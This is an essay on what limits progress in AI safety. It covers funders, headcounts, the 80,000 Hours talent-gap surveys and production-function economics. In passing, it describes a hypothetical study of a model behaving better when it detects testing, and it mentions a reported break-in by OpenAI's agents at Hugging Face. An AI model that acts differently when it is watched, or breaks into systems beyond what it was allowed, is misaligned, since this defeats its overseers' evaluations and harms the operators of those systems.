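# Talent, funding, mentorship and compute as limits on AI safety progress

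## What AI safety work needs, and who pays for it

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it focuses on catastrophes that more capable future systems might cause, for instance by pursuing aims their developers never intended or by helping someone build a weapon. The field is small, and the people who fund and staff it have disagreed for over a decade about what it lacks most. They have variously named money, researchers, experienced supervisors, grantmakers and computing power for experiments. Donors, training programmes and job-seekers base their decisions on which of these they believe is scarcest.

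### The work and where people do it

Technical researchers study how AI models behave and how to make them safer. Interpretability researchers, for example, trace a model's internal calculations to find out why it gave a particular answer. AI control researchers design safeguards that should hold even if the model works against the people using it. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for bad tendencies, such as deceiving users.

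*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a survey of about three years of posts and documents on hiring in the field, includes under policy work legal research, lobbying, compliance work and the writing of internal rules at AI companies. Field-building means bringing people into the field and training, connecting or placing them. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives as examples the research fellowship MATS, the AI safety student group at Harvard and shared offices such as Constellation.

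Most of this work happens at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run safety teams alongside the teams that build their models. Nonprofits include Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. Universities house groups such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where professors supervise doctoral students. Governments joined later, in 2023, when Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute and the United States set up what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A few startups also do safety research, including Goodfire, which works on interpretability.

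### One project, from idea to paper

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, two researchers a year or two out of university suspect that a language model behaves better when it detects that someone is testing it, and they want six months to find out. They will need a supervisor, a funder's decision, salaries, an organisation with operations staff, compute (the computing power to run the model) and access to the model.

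Junior researchers first need an experienced supervisor, who can tell them that another group ran the same test last year, or that their design would not distinguish a model that recognises tests from one that is merely cautious. Zurek found that senior people who could give this help are hard to find.

Next, the pair send a proposal to a foundation or fund, where a grantmaker (a person who finds, assesses and recommends grants) reads it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes the job. The grantmaker asks how much the project would matter if it went well, and whether these two people can carry it out. Applicants have reason to exaggerate their record, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts. Grantmakers in AI safety rely less on formal cost-effectiveness calculations than those in some other charitable fields, and more on rules of thumb, conversations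 with peers and the results of similar grants. They may pay for only part of the work, or promise more money if the project reaches a milestone. They also have reason to decide quickly, because an applicant may have a job offer. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours that two researchers leaving a major AI company had started a new organisation with a grant from her foundation. Both had other offers, and she thought they would probably have taken them if the foundation had decided more slowly.

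A grant has to cover a good deal more than salaries. In tax returns from the early 2020s, total spending was 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest nonprofits in the field, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research. At those ratios, a nonprofit that pays someone $100,000 a year must raise between $160,000 and $330,000. Some of the difference pays for operations staff, who, according to Zurek, manage contracts, run recruitment and make sure that salaries arrive on time. A researcher without a host organisation does much of this work alone, which leaves less time for research.

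In the experiment, the pair give the model thousands of tasks, some with signs of a test and some without, and grade what it does. They can do this with a commercial model over the internet, paying by the word. If they also want to look inside the model for some trace of it recognising a test, they need its weights, the numbers that training produced. They can download an openly released model and rent chips to run it on, but the companies don't release the weights of their best models.

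Access of that kind can draw outsiders into the companies. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) described economists and philosophers leaving universities for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and thought access might tempt them even more than money. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of American professors in such subjects.

After six months the pair write up their results, the supervisor criticizes the draft in detail, and they submit the paper to a conference. Some of what they needed was easier to buy than the rest. A grant can pay for salaries and rented chips within weeks, but it cannot quickly produce a supervisor with time to spare, and a small nonprofit could not raise enough money to make a company give access to its newest model.

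### Who pays

AI companies pay for their own safety teams from the same investment and revenue that fund their models. Outside the companies, the largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, which was created by Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has given over $8 billion across all causes since 2014, according to América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica*. A single grant can sustain an organisation. For example, Redwood Research, which investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face, runs on $36 million from Coefficient, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

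The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and tends to give organisations grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Long-Term Future Fund suits smaller projects, such as one person's retraining or independent research. Its median grant up to 2023 was about $23,000, compared with roughly $265,000 for Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants. Governments fund their own institutes and, through science agencies, some university research. For example, the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for a safety programme over 2023 and 2024, with a quarter of the money coming from Open Philanthropy.

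These funders are not fully independent of one another. The Long-Term Future Fund received about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and Zurek guesses that Coefficient supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, so a project that Coefficient will not fund may struggle to find another funder. This concentration also affects the evidence on what the field lacks. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose guide to grantmaking draws on interviews with Coefficient's staff, and Zurek warns that her own survey relies heavily on posts by Coefficient's grantmakers and by MATS.

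The staff of AI companies may soon join the funders of AI safety work. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). That sum is for charity of every kind, not just AI safety, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

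### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count. It lists organisations and estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) each has working on AI safety, counting two half-time researchers as one. It estimates that 67 active organisations have 604 FTEs doing technical work, and 49 have 500 doing non-technical work, mostly policy and advocacy. The total is about 1,100, compared with McAleese's 2022 estimate of 400. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours, also gave a figure of around 400.

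Each entry is partly a guess. McAleese checked an organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and its published work, then estimated a number by intuition. People who knew the organisations corrected some of his numbers upward and others downward. A researcher at the Berkeley centre put its technical staff at about 18, while the list had 10. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed for it did relevant work.

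In 2026 a participant in a forum debate extrapolated from the 2025 count and estimated that the field had roughly 1,400 FTEs. McAleese's growth rates, 21% a year for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones, give 1,381 after one more year. A Coefficient grantmaker replied, in a personal capacity, that 1,400 was probably too low because the 2025 count had missed company staff and academics whose research is relevant to safety. McAleese had made a similar point about his older estimate when he answered the forum question *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety/governance' number*, saying he suspected that the academic side had grown faster than the new nonprofits.

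McAleese's lists include 105 FTEs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked the companies for their own figures, got none, and turned to Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searches LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her March 2026 column, which ran in India as Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and Elon Musk's xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai also counted fellows on temporary contracts and people who stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, so the two counts measure somewhat different things. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind still called the estimates too low, but again gave no figures of their own. Replacing McAleese's 105 with 373 would raise his 2025 total to nearly 1,400 before any growth.

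One commenter on McAleese's post said that successive versions of the count had raised the figures for past years, and that if the pattern continued, the current number of technical researchers might be 50 to 100% too low. This argument is weaker than it seems because the 2025 version assigns every organisation its current size for each year since its founding, which inflates the figures for early years even if the current count is complete.

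A better reason to doubt the low figures comes from BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses. According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people it has reached now have full-time AI safety roles. In a field of 1,400, the former students of one seven-person organisation would make up most of the workforce, which is hard to believe unless BlueDot defines these roles very broadly. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes another 80,000 Hours estimate of "a few thousand people". Zurek could find no reliable figure for 2026. McAleese's 1,100 is a reasonable count of people at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, but the whole field probably numbers in the low thousands.

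### What it means to call one input the limit

An input is the limit on safety work if more of it would get more work done, while more of the others would change little. Suppose the two researchers have a supervisor, a host organisation and a model to test, but every fund has run out of money. A donation would then pay for a paper, while another keen applicant would just be rejected. Now suppose the funds have money to spare, but every suitable supervisor already has a full group. The same donation would achieve nothing this year, but an experienced researcher who agreed to take on students would help a good deal.

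The main limit on AI safety work can change quickly. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, a 2023 forum post, describes several years in which grantmakers could fund everything they found promising and still had money left, so the main problem was finding and training researchers. It then reports, mostly from word of mouth, that funding became the main limit within a month or two.

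Knowing what AI safety lacks most can help someone choosing a career decide whether to do research, supervise it, run an organisation, assess grants, or earn a high salary elsewhere and donate part of it. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argued that there were too few people to vet and create projects for the available money. He concluded that the next grantmakers his foundation hired would have unusually large effects. He was advertising those jobs at the time, which is a reason to look for other evidence before acting on his claim.

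Donors face a similar choice. Those who think money is short will give to research groups that have work ready to start, while those who think people are short may prefer to pay for training and must then decide what kind. 80,000 Hours reports that two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, expect about 2,000 people to go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with around 300 in fellowships for other roles. That is a very large intake for a field of a few thousand people at most. Zurek concludes that new programmes would still be worth starting if they aimed at more senior people or at jobs that research fellowships don't fill. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship, but only a few qualified ones when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship.

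## The late-2010s case that people were scarcer than money

Many of AI safety's early funders and staff came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. In its first years the movement concentrated on money. Its most successful organisation, GiveWell, recommends charities to donors, and its most distinctive career path was earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. In November 2015, 80,000 Hours published *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, in which its co-founder Benjamin Todd argued that this emphasis had become one of the movement's more serious mistakes.

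Todd used "talent gap" to mean, roughly, that one more suitable worker would advance a cause much further than a donation equal to that worker's salary. He thought that people had found funding gaps because they had looked for them. GiveWell, for instance, recommended the Against Malaria Foundation, which could spend millions of dollars with only a couple of staff. Someone generalizing from that charity would conclude that the movement needed several donors for every worker, but would conclude the opposite from GiveWell itself or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, neither of which needed much more money.

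### The argument of November 2015

Todd claimed that funders of AI safety already had more money than research groups could spend on good hires. In January 2015 Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants through the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Most of it was for technical work on AI, according to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (2015). Open Philanthropy added about $1 million, which Todd said was its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. He also knew of other major funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to pay safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones.

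Open Philanthropy's grant is weaker evidence for this than it looks. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* says the institute planned to give out about $6 million in its first round. After reading the proposals, Open Philanthropy's staff decided that the good ones deserved more money than was available, and added $1,186,000. So in the summer of 2015 the applicants were short of money, even though the institute was keeping some $4 million of Musk's gift for later. The example supports Todd in a different way, because one fairly small grant closed the gap. About $7 million paid for every project the funders thought good in a worldwide call for proposals.

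The Future of Humanity Institute and the Cambridge centre shared £1 million of the money, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Todd doubted that the two could fill all the posts their recent grants would pay for, though he gave no figures for vacancies or applicants. He also mentioned funders who held back because they were not convinced that anyone could make progress on the problem. Those funders wanted a convincing result, and Todd noted that earlier signs of progress had brought in large amounts of new money.

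Todd thought higher pay would not help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested in the research. He also made an argument about trust, though he called it especially uncertain and offered no data for it. If a donor hires ordinary computer scientists who don't care about the risks from AI, the donor can't easily tell from day to day whether they are making progress, and the scientists may not be able to guess which questions the donor thinks important. Contracts and supervision help a little but cost money. So once a donor has hired everyone who shares the goal, further spending buys much less. This would explain how a field could be short of people even though there were many programmers.

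Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years. Many people who were earning to give had only just started their careers, and he estimated that their donations would rise about tenfold in a couple of years. Open Philanthropy was granting several tens of millions of dollars a year and seemed to be planning for hundreds of millions. It might eventually give away $8 billion, which would earn $400 million a year at a 5% return, so it would have to give well over that amount each year to use the money up. Todd saw nothing that would multiply the number of trained workers at a similar rate. Existing staff would become more experienced, but newcomers would need time to learn the work and earn funders' trust.

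Todd also thought funding gaps were easier to close than staffing gaps because money is fungible. Any donor can pay for a research institute's new manager, but only someone who can manage researchers can do the job. He admitted that fungibility has advantages for people who focus on money. Advice about where to donate is useful to everyone, and someone who wants to devote 30% of their resources to a cause can donate 30% of their income but can rarely devote 30% of their career.

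Most of this rested on conversations and Todd's own estimates, but he suggested measuring the balance by asking leaders how much funding they would trade for a good hire. 80,000 Hours had already asked four professors of biomedical research a similar question. The lowest answer for an especially good researcher was around £100,000 a year, and two professors named sums in the millions.

### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

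80,000 Hours then asked organisations in effective altruism about their own hiring. It surveyed 16 of them in August 2016 for *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), and ran larger surveys in the next two summers, mostly at a forum for the movement's leaders in Oakland. Thirty-eight people answered at least some of the questions for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), and 37 did for *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

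In 2017 the leaders had to imagine that a typical recent hire had not become available to anyone until three years later, and name the sum that would have made up for the delay. In 2018 they had to imagine that the hire would stop working altogether for the next three years. Typical senior hires were directors of research or operations, and junior ones were research assistants, administrators and web developers.

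| Sum named for three years of a recent hire | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Senior hire, mean | $7.6 million | $7.4 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, mean | $1.2 million | $1.05 million |

The means are unreliable. Removing one extreme answer lowers the 2017 mean for senior hires from $7.6 million to $3.6 million, and when 80,000 Hours reprinted the 2017 results a year later, it gave the means as $8.2 million and $1.3 million. The medians are more reliable but don't show how much the leaders disagreed. In 2018, a tenth of them valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less and another tenth at $20 million or more. The new wording may also explain part of the rise in the medians, since losing someone who already knows the job could do more damage than having hired them later.

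Answers to other questions also suggested that people were scarcer than money, though less strongly. In 2018, leaders rated how much a lack of talent held their organisations back at 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a lack of funding at 1.5. In 2017, the median leader thought that doubling the organisation's funding would let it do 28% more good, while doubling its quality-adjusted pool of applicants would let it do 40% more. Only 18 people answered the 2017 question, but it is probably the better guide because it was about the future and compared both inputs in the same terms.

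These surveys covered more than AI safety. In each year, only eight respondents worked at places that did AI safety research, such as DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, while others worked on malaria or farm animals. The largest group, five people in 2017 and four in 2018, came from Open Philanthropy. A foundation that has trouble spending its money will not put a high value on receiving more.

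In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours did ask how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person to the community who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. For someone who could join an AI strategy team, the median was $1.43 million. But respondents had to guess what the foundation would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed it would come from that year's grants to similar work, and others from global health grants thirty years later, which they would have been much more willing to give up.

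### Why the organisations did not hire faster

Readers soon asked why, if a junior employee was worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, these organisations were together hiring only 30 to 50 people a year and turning away applicants who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*, and again in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018). The second article corrected nine misunderstandings, which 80,000 Hours admitted were partly its own fault.

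Its answer was that a high value for recent hires does not make hiring the top priority, because the leaders were valuing people they had already found, trained and come to trust. To hire another person, senior staff would have to spend weeks running a search and training someone who might not work out, when they could use that time to make grants, write reports or meet government officials.

80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) illustrates this with invented numbers. Three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 worth of a manager's time. After subtracting that cost, the best candidate is worth $50,000, the next $10,000 and the last nothing. The best produces only 36% more than the next but is worth five times as much to the organisation. An organisation that has already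 hired the best candidate would pay a lot to keep them but gain little or nothing from hiring the others.

Small organisations also limit how fast they grow. Most of those in the survey had fewer than 30 staff, and a team of that size can absorb only a few newcomers a year before people lose track of who is doing what. A better candidate for one of those places is very valuable, but the organisations still reject many good applicants. One commenter on the follow-up post concluded that the organisations had enough talented applicants but lacked the capacity to use them.

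The sums could also be high because the leaders valued extra donations so little. An organisation that can raise money whenever it has a plan for it gains almost nothing from an extra million, so its leader may ask for several million to give up an employee whose work is only moderately useful. In theory, leaders should have considered passing the money on to someone who needed it more, but 80,000 Hours suspected that many didn't. It also thought that most had answered intuitively, in a couple of minutes, and that some of the figures were probably wrong.

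The person who wrote the question explained in the comments that he had asked about past hires because he thought leaders could judge them more reliably than future ones, but he now thought this had probably been a mistake. By 2019, 80,000 Hours recommended against relying on the numbers when choosing a career, though it still took the answers as evidence that leaders valued their recent hires very highly. That seems right, because the surveys are decent evidence that leaders felt the lack of suitable people more than the lack of money, but a very poor measure of the difference.

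### How the premises had fared by 2021

Todd returned to the balance of money and people in *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), using figures he said he had mostly estimated off the top of his head. He estimated that donors had committed $46 billion to effective altruism, up from about $10 billion in 2015, and warned that he could be wrong by $10 billion. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund Open Philanthropy, accounted for $22.5 billion. The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had not existed in 2015, accounted for another $16.5 billion. Todd estimated that the movement had about 7,400 active members and assumed that the number had tripled since 2015.

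Open Philanthropy's giving grew much as Todd had expected, from about $30 million a year in 2014 and 2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017. It then held its giving steady for several years, partly to build up its own staff. Giving across the whole movement rose only 2.6-fold, from perhaps $160 million a year to $420 million. Todd had forecast a tenfold rise only for people who were earning to give, whom these totals don't count separately. But his figures imply that giving from all sources except Open Philanthropy rose from about $130 million to about $170 million, so donations from people earning to give could have risen tenfold only if they were very small in 2015. He also had the impression that several smaller funds had more than doubled, so his totals can't be very exact.

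By these estimates, donors' spending grew about as fast as the number of people, but the money they had not yet spent grew much faster. The movement was giving away about 1% of its capital a year, while the median leader at a 2020 forum thought it should give 3%. Todd called the excess a funding overhang and illustrated its growth with a simple calculation. For 2015, he assumed 2,500 people and a $10 billion fund. Employing 30% of the people at $100,000 each would cost donors $75 million a year, and paying out 2% of the fund would provide $200 million, leaving $125 million. For 2021, he assumed 7,500 people and $50 billion. At the same rates, salaries would cost $225 million and the fund would provide $1 billion, leaving $775 million.

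Todd described these numbers as semi-made-up, and they depend heavily on what a worker costs. At $300,000 each, which is close to what Redwood Research spent for every $100,000 of wages, there is no surplus in 2015 and the 2021 surplus falls to $325 million. But donors who wanted to spend everything within 30 years could pay out 3% or 4% a year, which would make both surpluses larger. The surplus still grows a great deal between the two years if either assumption changes, so its growth is more certain than its size.

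Some people doubted that the movement had grown at all. *Why hasn't effective altruism grown since 2015?* cited Google searches for the movement's name, which peaked in 2017 and fell back to roughly their 2015 level. In *The growth of effective altruism*, Todd agreed that the flow of newcomers was flat but preferred to count people already highly engaged. Their disagreement hardly affects whether people were scarcer than money, since slower growth in people would only have made the surplus of money larger.

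None of these totals separates AI safety from other causes, but Todd had the impression that money for work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety, had grown faster than money for global health. He also thought AI safety had been slow to absorb the money. Donors concerned about engineered pandemics could fund an existing profession of biosecurity experts, whereas AI safety had no such profession. This fits his 2015 claim that research groups could not quickly turn money into good hires. But money could create new places to work when an established scientist was willing to lead one. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million, its largest grant on AI risk up to then, to help the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

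The rise of FTX supported Todd's view that money can arrive much faster than trained people, since a handful of founders had added more than a third of the movement's funds within a few years. His 2015 essay focused less on how fast money can be lost, but in 2021 he warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value. The company collapsed the following year.

The claim that skills take years to acquire held for only some jobs. By November 2018, 80,000 Hours had seen jobs that were hard to fill two years earlier attract so many good applicants that employers could not tell the best ones apart. In a 2020 podcast, Todd said the movement had first needed money, then talented people of most kinds, and now needed specialists, managers and organisations able to train newcomers.

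Todd's 2021 estimates suggest how uneven the shortage had become across roles. He thought that one more person able to lead a large project, assess grants or find new ways to spend money well was typically worth at least $3 million a year in donations, and often more than $10 million. For supporting roles, such as research assistants and operations staff, his range was $400,000 to $4 million. These figures are guesses, made much like the survey answers he had learned to distrust. His count of vacancies, based on 80,000 Hours' job board, is more solid. He estimated that about 240 supporting roles came up each year, while perhaps 1,000 people early in their careers were looking for one. He thought the number of these jobs was limited by a shortage of leaders to create them.

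## How to tell which input limits a research field

Todd concluded in 2021 that a shortage of leaders was limiting the number of supporting jobs, which is a claim about how different kinds of staff combine. Economists can state such claims precisely and test them. They developed the tests for poor countries whose governments need to know whether schools, roads or credit would do most for growth.

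### Seniors, juniors and output

A production function gives the output for every combination of inputs. For a field with S senior researchers and J juniors, economists write Y = F(S, J), where Y is the amount of useful research. The marginal product of seniors is the extra output from one more senior with the number of juniors fixed. A fuller function would also include compute, grantmakers and operations staff, but two inputs are enough to show where the disagreements come from.

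Suppose a field has 20 seniors and 150 juniors. Each senior can supervise five juniors (real ratios vary a good deal), and a junior produces one paper a year with a supervisor and none without. The seniors have 100 places to offer, so the field produces 100 papers and 50 juniors have no supervisor. One more senior would raise output to 105 papers, while one more junior would add nothing. As a formula, output is the smaller of two numbers, the places on offer and the juniors available to fill them:

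Y = min(5S, J)

The shadow price of seniors is the amount by which output would rise if the field could call on one more of them. Economists calculate it with Lagrange's method of multipliers. If the field can call on at most A seniors and B juniors, the method adds a term for each limit to the output:

L = F(S, J) + λ(A − S) + μ(B − J)

At the best plan, no small change in S or J can raise L, so λ must equal the marginal product of seniors and μ that of juniors. If A rises by one, the term λ(A − S) grows by λ. The field may also rearrange its staff, but a small rearrangement adds nothing more because L is already flat at the best plan. Output therefore rises by λ, which is the shadow price of seniors. In the example, λ is 5. The shadow price of juniors, μ, is zero, as it is for any input the field has to spare.

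A shadow price can differ from a marginal product when something else also limits the field. If every fund had already committed its money for the year, a twenty-first senior researcher would still add five papers once hired. But that person's entering the job market would add no papers, because nobody could pay them.

With 30 seniors and 150 juniors, the field is in balance. Adding one senior or one junior alone would produce no more papers, but adding a senior and five juniors together would produce five more. Losing a senior would still reduce output by five papers. So a leader in a well-balanced organisation could truthfully put a very high value on keeping a senior colleague and no value on hiring another. This is another reason to be careful with 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey, which asked about losing existing staff.

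### How easily one input replaces another

The formula above allows no replacement at all, which is too strict for research. A junior without a supervisor can still learn something from colleagues and published papers, and a senior without juniors can still run experiments. Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function for cases like this, in which each input always adds something but adds less as it becomes more plentiful. The simplest version is a square root:

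Y = √(S × J)

With 20 seniors and 150 juniors, output is 54.8. One more senior adds about 1.37 and one more junior about 0.18, so a senior adds 7.5 times as much. This ratio equals the number of juniors per senior, because the marginal products are Y/(2S) for a senior and Y/(2J) for a junior. The formula's scale is arbitrary, so the output of 54.8 can't be compared with the earlier 100. Multiplying the formula by 1.83 would raise output to 100 without changing the ratio.

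Both formulas belong to a family with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the number of juniors per senior rises by 1%, the marginal product of a senior rises by 1/σ percent relative to that of a junior, which is 2% when σ is 0.5 and half a percent when σ is 2. If the formula counts each senior as five places and gives places and juniors equal weight, it is

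Y = [½(5S)^ρ + ½J^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

For the same 20 seniors and 150 juniors, it gives these results:

| σ | Output | One more senior adds | One more junior adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 100 | 5 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 120 | 3.6 | 0.32 | 11.3 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 122.5 | 3.06 | 0.41 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 123.7 | 2.78 | 0.45 | 6.1 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 125 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

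Output hardly changes from one row to the next once some replacement is possible, so people who disagree about σ could largely agree about a field's current output while expecting very different futures for it. If the field keeps its 20 seniors and recruits more and more juniors, output can never reach 200 when σ is 0.5. When σ is 1, output has no ceiling, but doubling it takes four times as many juniors. When σ is 2, the original 150 juniors would produce 37.5 even if every senior left. The ceiling that exists when σ is below 1 matters most for an input that might become almost unlimited, as AI labour could.

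Estimating σ for AI safety would require output records from many groups with different mixes of staff. Without those records, the claim that mentors limit the field rests partly on how many mentors there are and partly on a guess about how badly juniors do without a mentor.

In its 2015 article on talent gaps, 80,000 Hours suggested that economists could think of a talent constraint in terms of a different elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. This elasticity can hide a shortage. With the square-root formula, adding 1% more seniors or 1% more juniors raises output by about half a percent, even if the field has 150 seniors and only 20 juniors. The article's main definition avoids the problem by comparing one extra worker with a donation equal to that worker's salary.

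### Why a gap should close, and why it may last

A funder also has to consider what each person costs. Suppose a senior costs $300,000 a year, a junior costs $100,000, and output again follows the square-root formula. The field's 20 seniors and 150 juniors cost $21 million. An extra $100,000 spent on seniors adds 0.46 to output, while the same amount spent on juniors adds 0.18, so a funder who could hire both freely would hire more seniors and fewer juniors. For the same $21 million, 35 seniors and 105 juniors would raise output from 54.8 to 60.6. At that point a senior adds three times as much as a junior and costs three times as much, so moving money from one group to the other would not raise output further.

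Lagrange's method gives the general rule. The funder maximises F(S, J) while spending a fixed budget, and at the best plan

(marginal product of seniors ÷ cost of a senior) = (marginal product of juniors ÷ cost of a junior) = κ

where κ is the shadow price of money, or the output that one more dollar would buy. So it is no evidence of a shortage that a senior does three times as much good as a junior. A shortage appears only when seniors do more good per dollar. The rule also shows why "money or people" is an awkward choice. Money produces research only by paying for people and equipment, so a field can have the best possible mix of staff and still have a high κ, because it is too small.

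If senior researchers do much more good per dollar than junior researchers for years, something must be stopping funders from hiring more seniors. One possibility is that the supply of seniors grows slowly. A funder can offer a salary today, but people may need years of experience before they can supervise anyone. If the field keeps growing, the gap may persist even as more people are trained.

Another possibility is that employers cannot tell which applicants are good before hiring them. Suppose that half the applicants for senior posts could supervise five juniors each and the other half could supervise none. In the fixed-proportions example, a new hire would add 2.5 papers on average. An organisation could then correctly say that a good senior is worth twice what it expects from its next hire. Better references or a paid trial might help more than higher salaries, which would attract more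 applicants without making the good ones easier to recognise.

Restrictions on how money can be spent may also make the gap last. A government science agency may fund only universities, and a nonprofit may be unwilling to pay a newcomer several times what its existing staff earn. In AI safety, good projects can go unfunded while plenty of money remains unspent, because of a dominant funder's rules and its staff's limited time. Coefficient is one such funder.

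The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Training helps when the supply of researchers is slow to grow, but it would do little for a field that can't pay the experienced people it already has.

### Whether "bottleneck" means anything

Some people in AI safety dislike the word "bottleneck" because the field would do more work if it had either more money or more good researchers. In a factory with a bottleneck, speeding up any machine other than the slowest achieves nothing. So someone who calls talent the constraint in AI safety can only mean that its marginal product is higher than that of money. The difference may be small, because capable funders already choose how to divide their spending between training and research, and would move money towards whichever did more good.

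Others reply that the same mathematics covers both a factory and a research field. In the factory, the slowest machine has a positive shadow price and the other machines have shadow prices of zero. In a research field, every input may have a positive shadow price, but one may still be several times higher than the rest, and a donor would want to know which.

The reply is mathematically correct, but the word "bottleneck" can still mislead, as the objection holds. Someone who hears that mentors are the bottleneck may conclude that further donations to anything else are useless, which follows only if inputs can't replace one another. The argument that funders will already have balanced the inputs is weaker, because it assumes that they can buy whatever is scarce.

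Both descriptions can also be true at once. Suppose the 20 seniors and 150 juniors work in two groups, each of which needs seniors and juniors in fixed proportions. One has 10 seniors and 110 juniors and produces 50 papers, while the other has 10 seniors and 40 juniors and produces 40. A senior who joined a group at random would add 2.5 papers on average, and a junior would add 0.5. Both inputs therefore have a positive marginal product across the field, even though only seniors limit the first group and only juniors limit the second. Moving ten juniors from the first group to the second would add ten papers without hiring anyone.

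Discussions of shortages can easily overlook skilled people who exist but aren't available. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, distinguish countries with too few skilled workers from countries where employers can't get the workers who exist, for instance because licensing rules keep them out or because young people are waiting for government jobs. AI safety could have enough people able to supervise while most of them work at companies and take on no outside juniors. The field would then need secondments or part-time mentoring more than new training programmes.

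### Growth diagnostics

From the late 1980s, many developing countries adopted a standard list of market reforms, known as the Washington Consensus, with very uneven results. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, argued that a long list was the wrong approach. A government has limited political and administrative capacity, so it should find the few obstacles that do most to hold back growth and deal with those first. In simplified form, their reasoning is

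gain from easing an obstacle = its own multiplier, λ + side effects on activities that other obstacles distort

The side effects can be negative. If a country protects both steel and cars with tariffs, cutting the steel tariff makes steel cheaper but also encourages the country to make even more cars that it would do better to import. Because governments can rarely work out such effects in advance, Hausmann and colleagues advise them to look for the largest λ, where side effects are least likely to cancel the gain. In AI safety, a large new programme for junior researchers would have a negative side effect if senior researchers had to stop their own work to interview applicants.

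The most conspicuous problem may not have the largest λ. A heavy tax on foreign borrowing does little harm in a country where few people want to invest. Similarly, one policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, far more than it had places for, but adding places would achieve little if nobody could manage the graduates.

Brazil and El Salvador show how the method works, and why having little of something is weak evidence that it is the limit. Both countries had low savings and little schooling, and both had grown slowly despite serious reforms. In Brazil, the real overnight interest rate exceeded 30% in 1998, and growth sped up or slowed down with the country's access to foreign money. El Salvador had some of the lowest lending rates in Latin America, and when Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not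 rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that Brazil was short of savings and El Salvador was short of investments worth making. They applied the same reasoning to education, since the returns to schooling were among the highest in the region in Brazil but below average in El Salvador.

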